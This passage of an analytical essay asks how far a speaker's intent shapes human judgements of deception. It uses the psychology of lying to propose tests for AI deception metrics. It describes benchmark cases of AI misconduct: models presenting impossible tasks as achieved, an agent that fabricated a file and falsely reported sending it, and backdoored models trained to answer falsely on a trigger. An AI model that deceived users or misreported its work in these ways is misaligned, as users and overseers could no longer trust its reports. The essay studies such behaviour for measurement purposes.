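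For the most capable models, a single number representing belief, inferred from some of the responses, ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained roughly 60% to 90% of their variation. Predictions were much worse for weaker models. The probabilities that capable models stated outright were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief, so asking them directly is a reasonable start.

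Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, made several copies of the conversation at that point, and questioned the model separately in each copy. The model's beliefs shifted meaningfully as it reasoned. A researcher who wants to know whether a model believed that a street was quiet when it said so should therefore question the model in that conversation, not in a fresh one.

This method helps with the condition that the speaker doesn't share the false belief, and with the expected misleading score. It doesn't reveal a model's goals, because in many of the decisions the prompt supplied the payoffs or the rule to follow. The models also had no obvious reason to hide their beliefs. A model trying to sell the house could keep its 16 answers consistent with a quiet street, and the method would then recover the claim in its sales pitch instead of its belief.

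## How much does intent matter when people judge deception?

People who rate conversations for deception can't see a speaker's goals any better than researchers can see a language model's. But experiments can show how much weight their judgements give to what the speaker believed, what she was trying to do and what happened to the listener. Most of these experiments ask whether someone *lied*, and people often give a different answer when asked whether she *deceived* anyone.

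### Eight stories about lying

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) thought that a typical lie has three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and she means to deceive someone. They wrote stories for all eight combinations of these features and asked people to what extent the character in each had lied. In one, Katerina hasn't studied for a test, so she tells her mother that she is sick. Her mother takes her temperature, and Katerina is surprised to learn that she really is sick. Her statement was true, but she believed it was false and meant to deceive. Of 68 people, 50 thought she had lied, 14 thought she hadn't, and 4 couldn't say.

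If every feature counts, a story should score higher than any story that has only some of its features. The eight stories contain 19 such pairs. In all 19, most people gave the story with more features the higher score, and 18 of these results were significant at the 0.01 level. Coleman and Kay report this in their conclusion, which is quoted in hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English.

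This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a lie to have all three features. If a story that lacked any of them wasn't a lie, 12 of the 19 pairs should have been ties. People seem to judge a story as more of a lie for each feature it has. That is closer to a score with an added term for intention than to a gate, which gives zero to anything unintended.

Coleman and Kay also compared stories that swapped one feature for another. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive, and the falsity of the statement mattered least. The seller who has only visited on Sundays says something false, but she believes it and doesn't intend to deceive, so she should get a low score. Later researchers found much the same with a yes-or-no question. Nearly 80% of their participants called a dishonest statement that happened to be true a lie, but only 10% said this of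 an honest statement that was false.

None of the three features concerns what the listener ends up believing. A lie that fails because the buyer has already heard the lorries has all three, just like a lie that works. The misheard seller has none, although her buyer is misled. So the eight stories can't show how much the effect on the listener matters.

The ranking may also be partly specific to English. In *The Spanish notion of Lie*, Hardin (2010) found that the same general picture of a lie applied in Ecuadorian Spanish, but its features ranked differently. Hardin argues that culture matters more than Coleman and Kay allowed, especially for social lies.

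### Lies without an intention to deceive

If intention is only one feature among several, people should sometimes judge that a speaker lied without intending to deceive. In *No need for an intention to deceive?*, Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017) tested this in two experiments. Each participant read one of five scenarios and judged whether the speaker had lied, whether she intended to deceive anyone, and how moral her behaviour was.

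Some of the scenarios were *indifferent lies*, in which the speaker says something she believes is false but doesn't care whether anyone believes it. Suppose the house has already been sold and, to end a conversation quickly, the seller tells a chatty passer-by that the street is quiet. Participants called such statements lies but said the speaker did not intend to deceive.

The other scenarios were *bald-faced lies*, in which everyone knows the statement is false. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gives the example of Sally, who is married and having an affair with the secretary, Sue. The whole office knows, and Sally knows they know. As they leave the Christmas party together, Sally says she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. Philosophers have used such cases to argue that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, since Sally can't expect to fool anybody. But Rutschmann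 and Wiegmann found that participants widely attributed an intention to deceive to bald-faced liars. Either people think Sally hopes to fool someone, or they infer the intention from the fact that she lied, in which case their answers about intention are less informative than they look.

Krstić objected that someone who tells an indifferent lie still deceives the listener intentionally. The two researchers then showed 268 people a new example of an indifferent lie. Most agreed that the speaker had *deceived intentionally*, but most also denied that she had *an intention to deceive*. The two phrases sound interchangeable, and a questionnaire could easily use either. People may have answered differently because "intentionally" covers effects that a speaker knows about and accepts, while "an intention to" covers only what she aims for.

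### A robot at the reception desk

Kneer gave people a story and asked separate questions about lying, intending to deceive and actually deceiving. A hotel receptionist named Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want anyone to disturb her. When a guest asks to see her, Ken says she isn't in the hotel. The claim is false in one version because Mary is in her office, and true by accident in the other because she has just gone out without telling Ken. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions.

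Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed the checks. Each participant read one of the four versions, and the table shows the share who answered yes. Kneer states the figures for lying, and the others follow from his regression coefficients.

| Question | Claim false, human | Claim false, robot | Claim true by accident, human | Claim true by accident, robot |
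| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did Ken actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

When the claim is true by accident, Ken's attempt to mislead fails. Most people still say that he lied and intended to deceive, but fewer than one in five say that he deceived the guest. His case is like the seller's, who lies about traffic without knowing that the council has just banned lorries. Ordinary usage seems to fit the definition by Ward and colleagues, which doesn't count her as a deceiver, better than the three logical accounts that do.

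A formula that ignores failed attempts will therefore match raters' judgements well if they are asked whether Ken *deceived the guest*, but badly if they are asked whether he *lied*.

The experiment doesn't cover every kind of failure. The guest had no reason to doubt Ken, whereas the buyer who has heard the lorries rejects the seller's false statement. Because that statement is false, the share of people who say she lied should be closer to 92% than to the figures for an accidentally true claim. Kneer also didn't vary Ken's knowledge or purpose, so the results don't show what people would say about a receptionist who sincerely thought Mary was out.

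Participants judged the robot and the human similarly on most questions. The clearest exception was that when the claim was true, fewer said the robot had intended to deceive (78%, against 97% for the human). Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents just as it does to people, and argues that what matters for how we treat robots is how people see them, whatever demanding philosophical accounts of intention imply.

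That conclusion may be a bit too strong. The story tells readers what the robot "knows" and "thinks", so they only have to accept the description, whereas someone reading a chatbot's sales pitch has to work out whether the chatbot knew about the traffic. Context also matters, as Kneer acknowledges. In another study he co-authored, people were unwilling to say that an AI system had wanted to make a painting, even when they accepted that the painting was art.

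### Misleading without lying

A speaker can also mislead someone without saying anything she believes is false. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn describes a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he was killed soon afterwards. If the doctor says "He's fine", she lies. If she says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", most people would say that she misleads the woman but doesn't lie. Ratings of lying therefore can't simply replace ratings of deception in tests of a formula meant to detect misleading truths, such as the remark about a house's many bathrooms.

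Experiments on implied falsehoods come close to varying the speaker's intention while keeping her words the same. Weissman and Terkourafi (2019) wrote 15 stories in which a speaker implies something she doesn't believe, and participants thought she was lying in only two. Viebahn reports that Wiegmann repeated the study with similar results, then ran a version that said explicitly that the speaker intended the listener to believe the implied claim. Ratings for lying rose in all 15 stories, and in nine they were clearly above the middle of the scale.

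This is good evidence that information about intention affects judgements, but it may overstate how much intention itself matters. Readers who are told what the speaker wants the listener to believe also learn what she was implying. Some may have missed that implication in the original version, or thought she didn't mean it.

People don't seem to distinguish lying from misleading when they make moral judgements. *Is lying morally different from misleading?* found that participants considered the two about equally bad, expected similar consequences for future trust, and drew roughly the same conclusions about the speaker's character. A person rating how *deceptive* a seller is may therefore treat a false statement and a misleading true one alike, even if they would call only the false statement a lie. However, when participants had to choose how they would deceive someone themselves, a clear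 majority preferred to mislead.

Few experiments have people rate how "deceptive" something is. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes one in which 498 people each read about one of three robots and rated how deceptive its behaviour was. One robot lied, another concealed an ability or internal state, and the third gave the impression of having one that it lacked. People rated the concealment as the most deceptive and approved of it the least. This result doesn't fit Mahon's doubt that keeping someone ignorant is deception, though the three stories may have differed in other ways, such as how much harm people imagined.

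Researchers have studied self-deception more closely. Isern Mas and Rodríguez Hannikainen, in *Self-Deception*, found that people treat intent, a change of belief or a motive as enough on its own for self-deception, but treat none of them as necessary. A further experiment measured how each participant weighed these features. Most participants added several together, and only a minority treated one feature, or a fixed combination, as decisive. This suggests that the first result was not mainly due to different people using different definitions. If people judge the deception of others in a similar way, most individual raters might give a middling score to an honest mistake that badly misleads a buyer, rather than splitting between high and low scores. But self-deception is an unusual case, and the pattern may not apply to deceiving others.

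### Calculating what people will infer

Raters usually have to infer a speaker's intention from what she does. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of how people make this inference and compares it with people's answers. The model uses the earlier version of the counterfactual test that Ashton applied to the man who bombs a plane for the insurance.

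Each case is a version of the trolley problem in which a man named Hank throws a switch that sends the trolley from the main track to a side track. To test whether he intended an outcome, the model removes that outcome from his causal diagram, instead of guaranteeing it, and checks whether he would still throw the switch.

An observer doesn't know what Hank wants, so the model assigns probabilities to his possible motives. It assumes that most people want to save lives, a few want to kill, and some value a brother far more than a stranger. It draws many possible Hanks at random, works out what each would do, and discards those who would not have thrown the switch. The share of the remaining Hanks who acted in order to kill is the estimated probability that the real Hank did. This estimate stays low if he turns the trolley away from five people and towards one, because almost anyone might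 have done the same, but it rises if he turns the trolley away from one person and towards five, because few well-meaning Hanks remain.

The researchers asked 100 people about 11 arrangements, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Their questions included whether Hank threw the switch "in order to" kill the people on the side track, whether he did it to save those on the main track, and whether it was morally permissible. In every arrangement, people were more likely to say that he acted to save than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to say he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. Overall, the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's answers.

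This is far higher than any correlation between a deception score and human ratings, but the comparison is unfair. The trolley results are averages over 100 people, which removes most individual disagreement, and the cases are simple and very similar to each other. The model also had several free parameters, and the paper reports no test on new arrangements, though a version with three parameters still reached 0.95.

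A more serious limitation is that all 11 arrangements had the same layout, in which killing the person on the side track is never a means of saving anyone. The experiment therefore tests how people infer a person's wishes from a choice, but hardly tests whether they separate means from side effects as the model does. For evidence of that, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on an older finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible on a looped track, where hitting one man stops the trolley. This fits the model's result that the agent intends to hit him.

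The same reasoning could supply the probability that a seller intended to mislead. Suppose a rater thinks that 70% of sellers know when their street is noisy, that half of those would say "quiet" anyway to get the sale, and that sellers who don't know always say "quiet". When a seller on a noisy street says "quiet", the probability that she intended to mislead is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.54

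If the rater learns that she has lived there for ten years and raises the 70% to 95%, the probability becomes about 0.90. Her words and their effect on the buyer haven't changed, but most raters would probably consider her more deceptive.

The model predicted whether people would find Hank's action permissible by giving his inferred intention to harm a weight of 0.8 and the number of lives saved or lost a weight of 0.2. These weights depend on how the researchers scaled the two quantities, so they don't show that intention matters four times as much as outcomes. They also apply to judgements of permissibility, which differ from judgements of how deceptive someone was.

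### A simple definition of "intentionally"

*A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) proposes that, as people use the word, someone did something intentionally to the extent that it happened because of how much they wanted it to happen, or not to happen. The desire also has to cause it in the usual way, through a decision. If a king's advisers read his wishes with a brain scanner and build a bridge before he has decided anything, his wish caused the bridge, but he didn't build it intentionally.

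In their first study, 195 people read 19 short sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne stole a pound of peaches". Half rated how intentional each action was, and the rest rated how far it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96. Such a high correlation is less impressive because the sentences ranged from plainly involuntary to plainly deliberate, and asking whether something depended on what Anne wanted is nearly the same as asking whether she did it intentionally. Because both sets of ratings came from people, the result supports a definition of intent but doesn't show that anyone can calculate it.

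The later studies used harder cases.

| Case | "Intentionally" | Caused by the person's attitude | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice sees Bob, whom she wants to kill, and runs him over | 6.78 | 6.17 | 1–7 |
| Alice, driving to buy a gun to kill Bob, hits him by accident | 2.76 | 3.48 | 1–7 |
| Someone tries something that seems very unlikely to work, and it works | 4.64 | 4.88 | 1–7 |
| A chairman's programme harms the environment | 7.26 | 7.23 | 1–9 |
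| A chairman's programme helps the environment | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1–9 |

Alice's accident is essentially the same as the case of Louis and his uncle, and people mostly agree with Ward and colleagues that she did not kill Bob intentionally. The third row averages three stories, including one about a bowler who doubts he can knock over very heavy pins. People rated the statement that these agents *believed* they would succeed at only 2.24 out of 7. This supports Ashton's requirement that an intended result need not be likely, and counts against definitions that require the speaker to know she will succeed.

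Luck also affects whether people call an act intentional. In an earlier experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a poor marksman's hand slips, but his wild shot hits the bull's-eye. Only 28% of people said he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% for an expert who made a perfect shot. Quillien argues in *Luck and Intentional Action* that when success is left to chance, people see the agent's desire as only a weak cause of it. Suppose the seller says "quiet" just as a lorry drowns her out, and the buyer takes her smile to mean yes. She intended to mislead him and he is misled, but some raters might deny that she misled him intentionally.

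### Harmful side effects

The chairman in the last two rows comes from another of Knobe's experiments, published in 2003. A vice-president proposes a programme that will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as possible. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. In another version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. People say that he harmed the environment intentionally, but not that he helped it intentionally.

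When Quillien and German repeated the experiment with 198 people, each of whom read one version, the gap was more than four points on a nine-point scale. The counterfactual test of intention gives the same answer in both versions, because the chairman would have started the programme even if it had not affected the environment. Under that test, the harm and the help are both side effects.

Quillien and German explain the gap by what people think the chairman *should* have cared about. When readers ask why the environment suffered, they imagine a chairman with a more normal concern for it. That chairman would have rejected the harmful programme, so the real chairman's indifference seems to have caused the harm. In the helpful version, a more caring chairman would have done the same thing, so the real chairman's attitude seems to make no difference.

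Other researchers disagree about the cause. Some think people say "intentionally" to blame the chairman, or that emotion distorts their use of the word. Machery thinks morality isn't essential and that people call a side effect intentional when it is a cost the agent accepts in return for a benefit. For example, they say someone who pays an extra dollar for a larger drink pays the dollar intentionally. On any of these views, a rater's answer to "Did she mislead him intentionally?" can depend on more than the speaker's aim.

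The seller may know that the buyer will repeat her lie about the quiet street to a friend, and not care. Raters may then say that she misled the friend intentionally if he buys the noisy house next door, but not if the false belief does him no harm. The teacher who simplifies the atom also knows that her pupils will form some false beliefs, but because the simplification helps them, people will probably not say that she misleads them intentionally.

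This makes it harder to use people's ratings of intention as a separate term in a formula. A high rating may partly reflect how bad the outcome was, which a measure such as regret already captures. Asking whether the seller spoke *in order to* make the friend believe something false would probably reduce the problem. Few people would say that the chairman started the programme in order to harm the environment.

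The effect shouldn't lead people to judge that the mistaken seller deceived her buyer intentionally, however much the buyer loses. The chairman knew about the harm in advance, but the seller doesn't know she is misleading anyone.

### Wrongness and blame

Fiery Cushman (2008) found that when people judge whether an action was *wrong*, they rely mainly on what the person believed and wanted. When they decide how much *blame* or punishment the person deserves, they also consider the harm the person caused. By this pattern, people would judge a seller's failed lie to be about as wrong as a successful one, but would blame the seller less for it.

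Kneer's results on blame fit this. People blamed Ken less when his claim was true by accident, although his intention was the same. The difference was clear but small, and whether the claim was true accounts for only about 5% of the variation in blame. Almost everyone said that Ken had deceived the guest when his claim was false, but fewer than one in five said so when it was true. The outcome therefore affected judgements of deception much more than it affected blame. People blamed the robot about as much as the human.

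People can also consider a lie immoral without thinking it should have legal consequences. In surveys of 832 German students and another 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States, participants were generally more likely to call a negotiator's lie immoral than to say that it should let the other side cancel the contract. For example, they often condemned lies about alternative offers but didn't think these lies justified cancelling. Raters might therefore judge a seller who invents a rival bidder more harshly if they are thinking about her honesty than if they are thinking about whether the buyer should get his money back.

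### Predictions for the mistaken seller and the failed lie

These experiments suggest that raters will judge the two sellers differently depending on which question the raters are asked. In the table, the failed liar is the seller whose buyer has already heard the lorries.

| Question | Mistaken seller | Failed liar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did she lie? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Did she intend to deceive him? | No | Mostly yes |
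| Did she deceive him? | Uncertain | Mostly no |
| Was what she said wrong? | Mostly no, unless she was careless | Yes, about as wrong as a successful lie |
| How much blame does she deserve? | Some, if she should have checked | Somewhat less than for a successful lie |

The most important open question is whether people would say that the mistaken seller *deceived* the buyer. The experiments on lying suggest they would say she didn't, but those results may not carry over, because lying depends heavily on what the speaker believes, while deceiving depends much more on what happens to the listener. Some people may also use "deceive" in its dictionary sense, by which she did deceive the buyer.

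Researchers who validate deception scores usually ask raters *how deceptive* a speaker was, which can be read in two ways. Raters may judge the seller's character or conduct, which would put the failed liar near the top of the scale and the mistaken seller near the bottom, or they may judge the effect of her words on the buyer, which would reverse the order. Belief misalignment is calculated from the real buyer's beliefs and scores the mistaken seller higher, so it would match the ratings of people who judge the effect on the buyer but not those of people who judge the seller.

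## Does adding intent bring a formal measure closer to human ratings?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether adding intent brings a formal measure of deception closer to human ratings. A direct test would add a term for the speaker's intention to an existing measure and compare both versions with the same human ratings. Separately, psychologists have shown that a speaker's aims affect how people judge her, and AI researchers have shown that effect-based scores correlate with human ratings. Several studies from 2026 come close to a direct test, and the 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues already contains most of the data for a first attempt.

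### Labels that refer to the speaker's mind

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used a language model as a monitor to judge whether other models' answers were deceptive. The monitor receives the question, the other model's written reasoning and answer, and a reference such as the true statement. It may flag an answer only if it can identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence suggests the misleading was deliberate. Its instructions tell it not to infer intent just because an answer is wrong, harmful or confident, or because the prompt asked for a wrong answer.

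The monitor agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive answers. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that people also called deceptive with the share of answers people called deceptive that the monitor flagged. A perfect score is 1.) But this doesn't show that the requirement of deliberateness helped, because there is no score for a monitor without it. Someone could easily get one by deleting the requirement and running the monitor again on the same answers. The comparison would be informative only if the annotators had used their own idea of deception. If they had followed the monitor's criteria, changing those criteria would lower agreement regardless of what people ordinarily mean by deception.

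*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It tests seven language models on software tasks, half of which have impossible requirements, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. On these tasks, a response counts as "active" deception if the model recognises in its written reasoning that the goal is impossible but still presents it as achievable. If the model doesn't notice, the response counts as a hallucination or capability failure. In the other tasks, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, and any substantial help counts as "passive" deception.

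Two researchers each labelled 50 active and 50 passive responses. They agreed on 92% of the active cases and 90% of the passive ones. Since they used the same criteria as the study's automatic judge, their agreement shows that people can consistently apply a definition that refers to the speaker's knowledge, but not that the definition matches what people mean by "deceptive". The passive cases are also weak evidence of the model's own intention, because the aim of misleading someone comes from the user, who states it in the request.

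A definition can also refer to the speaker's mind without mentioning intent. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps and then report to the user. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues judge whether such a report is materially misleading, without considering the agent's subjective intent. But they excuse an agent that trusts a corrupted tool result it had no reason to suspect. Two of their three kinds of deception, concealment and equivocation, also require that the agent already knew the fact it left out or obscured.

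Across the nine models tested, these two kinds make up 71 of the 414 cases with an agreed type. The other 343 are false claims that the record of the task contradicts. Because the record shows what an agent had seen by each step, researchers could test how much the agent's knowledge matters to people by asking them to rate false claims from agents that had seen the contrary evidence and from agents that hadn't. The current labels come from a language model that judges each case three times, so they can't show how people would rate the reports.

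### Experts who rated intent

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) asked eleven experts in data visualisation directly about intent. Each expert saw 12 misleading charts about COVID-19 from social media, with the error in each chart named. They rated from 0 to 6 how far each of nine possible intents had contributed. Five of these were deliberate, such as reporting only part of the data, and four were innocent, such as not knowing how to design a chart.

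The experts' answers depended heavily on the kind of error. They gave selective reporting 24% of the total attribution for cherry-picked data, but almost none for design faults such as a truncated axis. They gave lack of skill 13% to 28% for design faults and 2% to 14% for errors of reasoning. The researchers also gave the charts to 16 AI models, whose similarity to the experts ranged from 0.44 to 0.73, where 1 means an identical pattern of attributions.

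So people readily infer an intention from the form of a misleading message, and current models do this somewhat differently. But nobody has established what the charts' designers intended, so the experts may have been wrong. The experts also didn't rate how deceptive each chart was overall, so there are no ratings to test a formula with an intent term against.

### Asking the speaker what it believes

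Asad and colleagues also tried a simple way to measure part of what an intention term requires. They asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend that answer if challenged. When the prompt asked for a false answer, models rated their deceptive answers as only 5% to 12% likely to be true on average, but rated their ability to defend them noticeably higher.

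Low reported belief also helped identify deceptive answers when the prompt hadn't asked for a falsehood. Asad and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On two sets of questions, that chance was 0.88 and 0.86 for the Qwen model, and 0.72 and 0.83 for the GLM model.

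A formula could use this report as evidence that the speaker doesn't share the false belief. But some models had been trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. On average, two of them rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true. If those reports were sincere, the models resembled the mistaken seller, and a formula based on reported belief wouldn't count their answers as deceptive. If the reports were insincere, the formula would wrongly classify a lie as an honest mistake. Either way, the report covers only the model's own belief and doesn't show what it wants the listener to believe.

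### A first test with existing dialogues

An instruction to lie is an imperfect but usable stand-in for an intention to mislead. The speakers in the 2025 study were given four kinds of prompt. In the house sale, the default prompt only described the situation. The others told the seller to lie about the house, to be honest while trying to persuade the buyer, or to get him to the showing "at all costs". Abdulhai and colleagues say that comparing prompts helps to "isolate the effect of intent", but their appendix compares them only on belief misalignment. It doesn't split the human ratings by prompt, or give the number of the 60 rated dialogues that came from each.

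Anyone with the ratings and the prompt labels could fit a simple regression:

rating = a + b × misalignment + c × L

Here L is 1 if the speaker's prompt included an instruction to lie and 0 otherwise, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the ratings. If c is clearly above zero, raters gave harsher judgements to speakers with instructions to lie than to other speakers who misled their listeners just as much.

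This is easier to detect because the instruction to lie and belief misalignment are barely correlated. The table shows the published misalignment scores averaged over eight language models, on the study's rescaled 0 to 1 range.

| Task | Default prompt | Instruction to lie | Instruction to be honest | Instruction to succeed at all costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House showing | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
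| Nutrition advice | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Charity | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Negotiation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

In the negotiation, sellers told to lie left their buyers slightly better informed on average than sellers told to be honest, though the honest average covers only seven models. Across all the tasks, the lying prompt gave the higher score in only 16 of the 31 pairs of scores for the same model. The abstract says that prompting can increase deceptiveness by as much as 31%, but this seems to be the largest single rise, from 0.16 to 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the negotiation.

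Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that honest models may have confused the listener with too many caveats. Errors in estimating the listener's beliefs could also hide a real difference. In any case, the dialogues probably include some failed attempts to mislead and some honest speakers whose listeners ended up more wrong than before, which are the cases needed to test intention.

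Sixty dialogues might be enough to detect a fairly small effect. With one average rating per dialogue, adding the instruction to lie to belief misalignment would be a statistically significant improvement if it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.788 to about 0.80. A reanalysis should start from the dialogues because the published summaries conflict. The main text says that the instruction to lie raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by more than 0.6 in the negotiation, but one appendix table implies changes of −0.01 and 0.10, and another lists −0.16 and −0.11.

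A positive c might mean that raters noticed the intention, or only that models instructed to lie used pushier language or told more outright falsehoods. Adding the number of false statements to the regression would help separate these explanations. The prompts also mean different things in different tasks. The charity worker's default prompt instructs the model to inform the user as accurately as possible, and the nutritionist's "at all costs" prompt refers only to methods that truly boost energy. Since every speaker knew the facts, the dialogues can't show how raters treat a sincere mistake.

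The same study allows a second test. Its deception count already relies on a judging model's view of the speaker's intention, so putting that score in a regression with belief misalignment would literally add an intention term to an effect-based measure. How well the combination would do depends on the correlation between the two scores, which the study doesn't report. The squared correlation of the best combination is

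R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores' correlations with the ratings (0.788 and 0.672), and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If r₁₂ is 0.5, the combination reaches 0.85. If it is 0.7, the combination reaches 0.81, and at about 0.85 it is no better than belief misalignment alone. Somebody could settle this with a few lines of code.

### An example with invented ratings

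Suppose people rate four sellers for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. **These ratings are invented** to show how the formulas would behave.

| Seller | Buyer misled? | Intention to mislead? | Invented rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies and is believed | Yes | Yes | 4.6 |
| Is sincerely mistaken and is believed | Yes | No | 2.0 |
| Lies and isn't believed | No | Yes | 3.8 |
| Is honest | No | No | 1.2 |

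Let E be 1 if the buyer is misled and I be 1 if the seller intended to mislead him. Effect alone (E) correlates with these ratings at only 0.29, mainly because it gives the failed liar the same score as the honest seller. A yes-or-no gate (E × I) reaches 0.72. Intent alone reaches 0.96. Adding the two fits exactly:

rating = 1.2 + 0.8 × E + 2.6 × I

It fits exactly because the invented raters are perfectly consistent. They add 2.6 points for an intention to mislead, whether or not the lie works, and 0.8 for a misled buyer, whether or not the seller meant it. The fit also depends on the weight given to intent. In the earlier formula D + w × I, where a misled buyer has a D of 0.4, the best value of w for these raters is 1.3. A researcher who guessed 0.3 would get a correlation of 0.81.

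Other raters would favour other formulas. The next table adds two more invented groups of raters. The first gives 4.6 to the successful liar and 1.2 to everyone else, in line with the traditional definition of deception. The second gives 4.6 to any seller whose buyer is misled and 1.2 to the rest.

| What the raters care about | Effect alone | Gate | Intent alone | Effect plus intent, with fitted weights |
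| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent and effect separately | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Only lies that succeed | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Only the effect | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the fitted formula matches the ratings perfectly by giving intent a weight of zero. To show that intent matters, a formula that includes it would have to predict new ratings better than one that uses effect alone.

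### Too few mistakes and failed lies

The example has equal numbers of all four types of seller, but a real collection of dialogues may contain almost only successful liars and honest speakers. Effect and intent would then nearly always be both present or both absent.

Suppose the first invented group of raters, who care over three times as much about intent as about effect, rates 60 dialogues. To make the raters more realistic, suppose each rating also varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The expected correlations depend strongly on the mix of sellers.

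| Sellers in the sample | Effect alone | Effect plus intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 of each kind | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 28 successful liars, 28 honest, 2 mistaken, 2 failed liars | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 30 successful liars, 30 honest | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The raters are the same in every row. In the middle row, effect alone correlates with their ratings about as strongly as belief misalignment did with human ratings in the 2025 study, although these raters care mainly about intent. The real raters may have been quite different, but without more information about the dialogues, a correlation of 0.79 can't rule out that they also cared mainly about intent.

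Liu and colleagues report a sample with few mistakes. When users applied no pressure and offered no rewards, 49.88% of the responses to impossible tasks were deceptive and only 2.02%, or about 17 out of 840, were failures to notice the problem. A definition that ignored what the models knew would count both kinds as misleading. The share of responses labelled misleading would rise from about 50% to 52%, and these labels would have a correlation of about 0.96 with labels that counted only the deceptive responses. No set of human ratings could do much to show which definition was better, and a sample of 60 such responses would contain only about one mistake.

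Collecting more dialogues of the same kind would be inefficient, since most would add nothing to the comparison. It would be better to create dialogues that contain mistakes or failed lies, or to choose more such dialogues for rating.

### Raters who guess the intention

Even a balanced sample can hide the importance of intent if raters have to guess it. Suppose the first invented group learn only whether the buyer ended up with a false belief. They think there is a 70% chance that the seller intended to mislead if the buyer has a false belief, and a 20% chance if not. They rate the two sellers whose buyers have false beliefs at 1.2 + 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.7 = 3.82 and the other two at 1.2 + 2.6 × 0.2 = 1.72.

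Effect alone now correlates perfectly with the ratings, and the sellers' actual intentions have a correlation of zero. These raters care about intent exactly as much as before, but they are using the effect as evidence of it, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that people don't care about intent.

Blasilli and Angelini found something similar with AI models. They showed the models 130 misleading charts from a gallery run by visualisation researchers, and in some trials told them the chart was misleading. This raised the models' scores for deliberate intents, especially in the larger models, although it gave them no new information about the author. People may not react the same way, but the result is a good reason to check whether they do.

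Using raters' judgements of what the seller intended as the intent term would only partly solve the problem, because those judgements may also depend on how bad the outcome was, as in the chairman case. It is safer to use the intention that the experimenter gave the seller.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would separately vary what the seller knows, what she wants and whether the buyer is misled. In every condition, the seller can say "It's a very quiet street" about the same noisy street.

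| What the seller knows | Why she says it | If the buyer believes her | If he doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The street is noisy | To sell the house | Her lie works | He has heard the lorries, and her lie fails |
| The street is noisy | As a joke, while a lorry passes | He misses the irony | He laughs |
| She thinks it is quiet | To sell the house | He shares her mistake | He has heard the lorries |
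| She thinks it is quiet | To fill a silence | He shares her mistake | He has heard the lorries |

Each row has two versions, making eight in all. An intent-based definition predicts that the liar in the first row will get a higher deception rating than the others, because she is the only one who both knows the truth and wants the buyer to believe otherwise. If raters care about knowledge alone, the joker should get a high rating too. If they distrust anyone with something to sell, the mistaken seller in the third row will get a higher rating than the one in the fourth. The two versions of the first row help to choose between formulas, since a formula that treats intent as a gate predicts a low rating for the failed lie, while one that adds intent as a separate term predicts a fairly high rating.

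Because the words are the same in all eight versions, any score based only on them is also the same, and differences between the ratings must come from the rest of the story. The buyer should lose the same amount whenever he is misled, or raters might be reacting to the size of the loss. The experiment would also need some sellers who say that the street is noisy, to show how raters score ordinary honesty.

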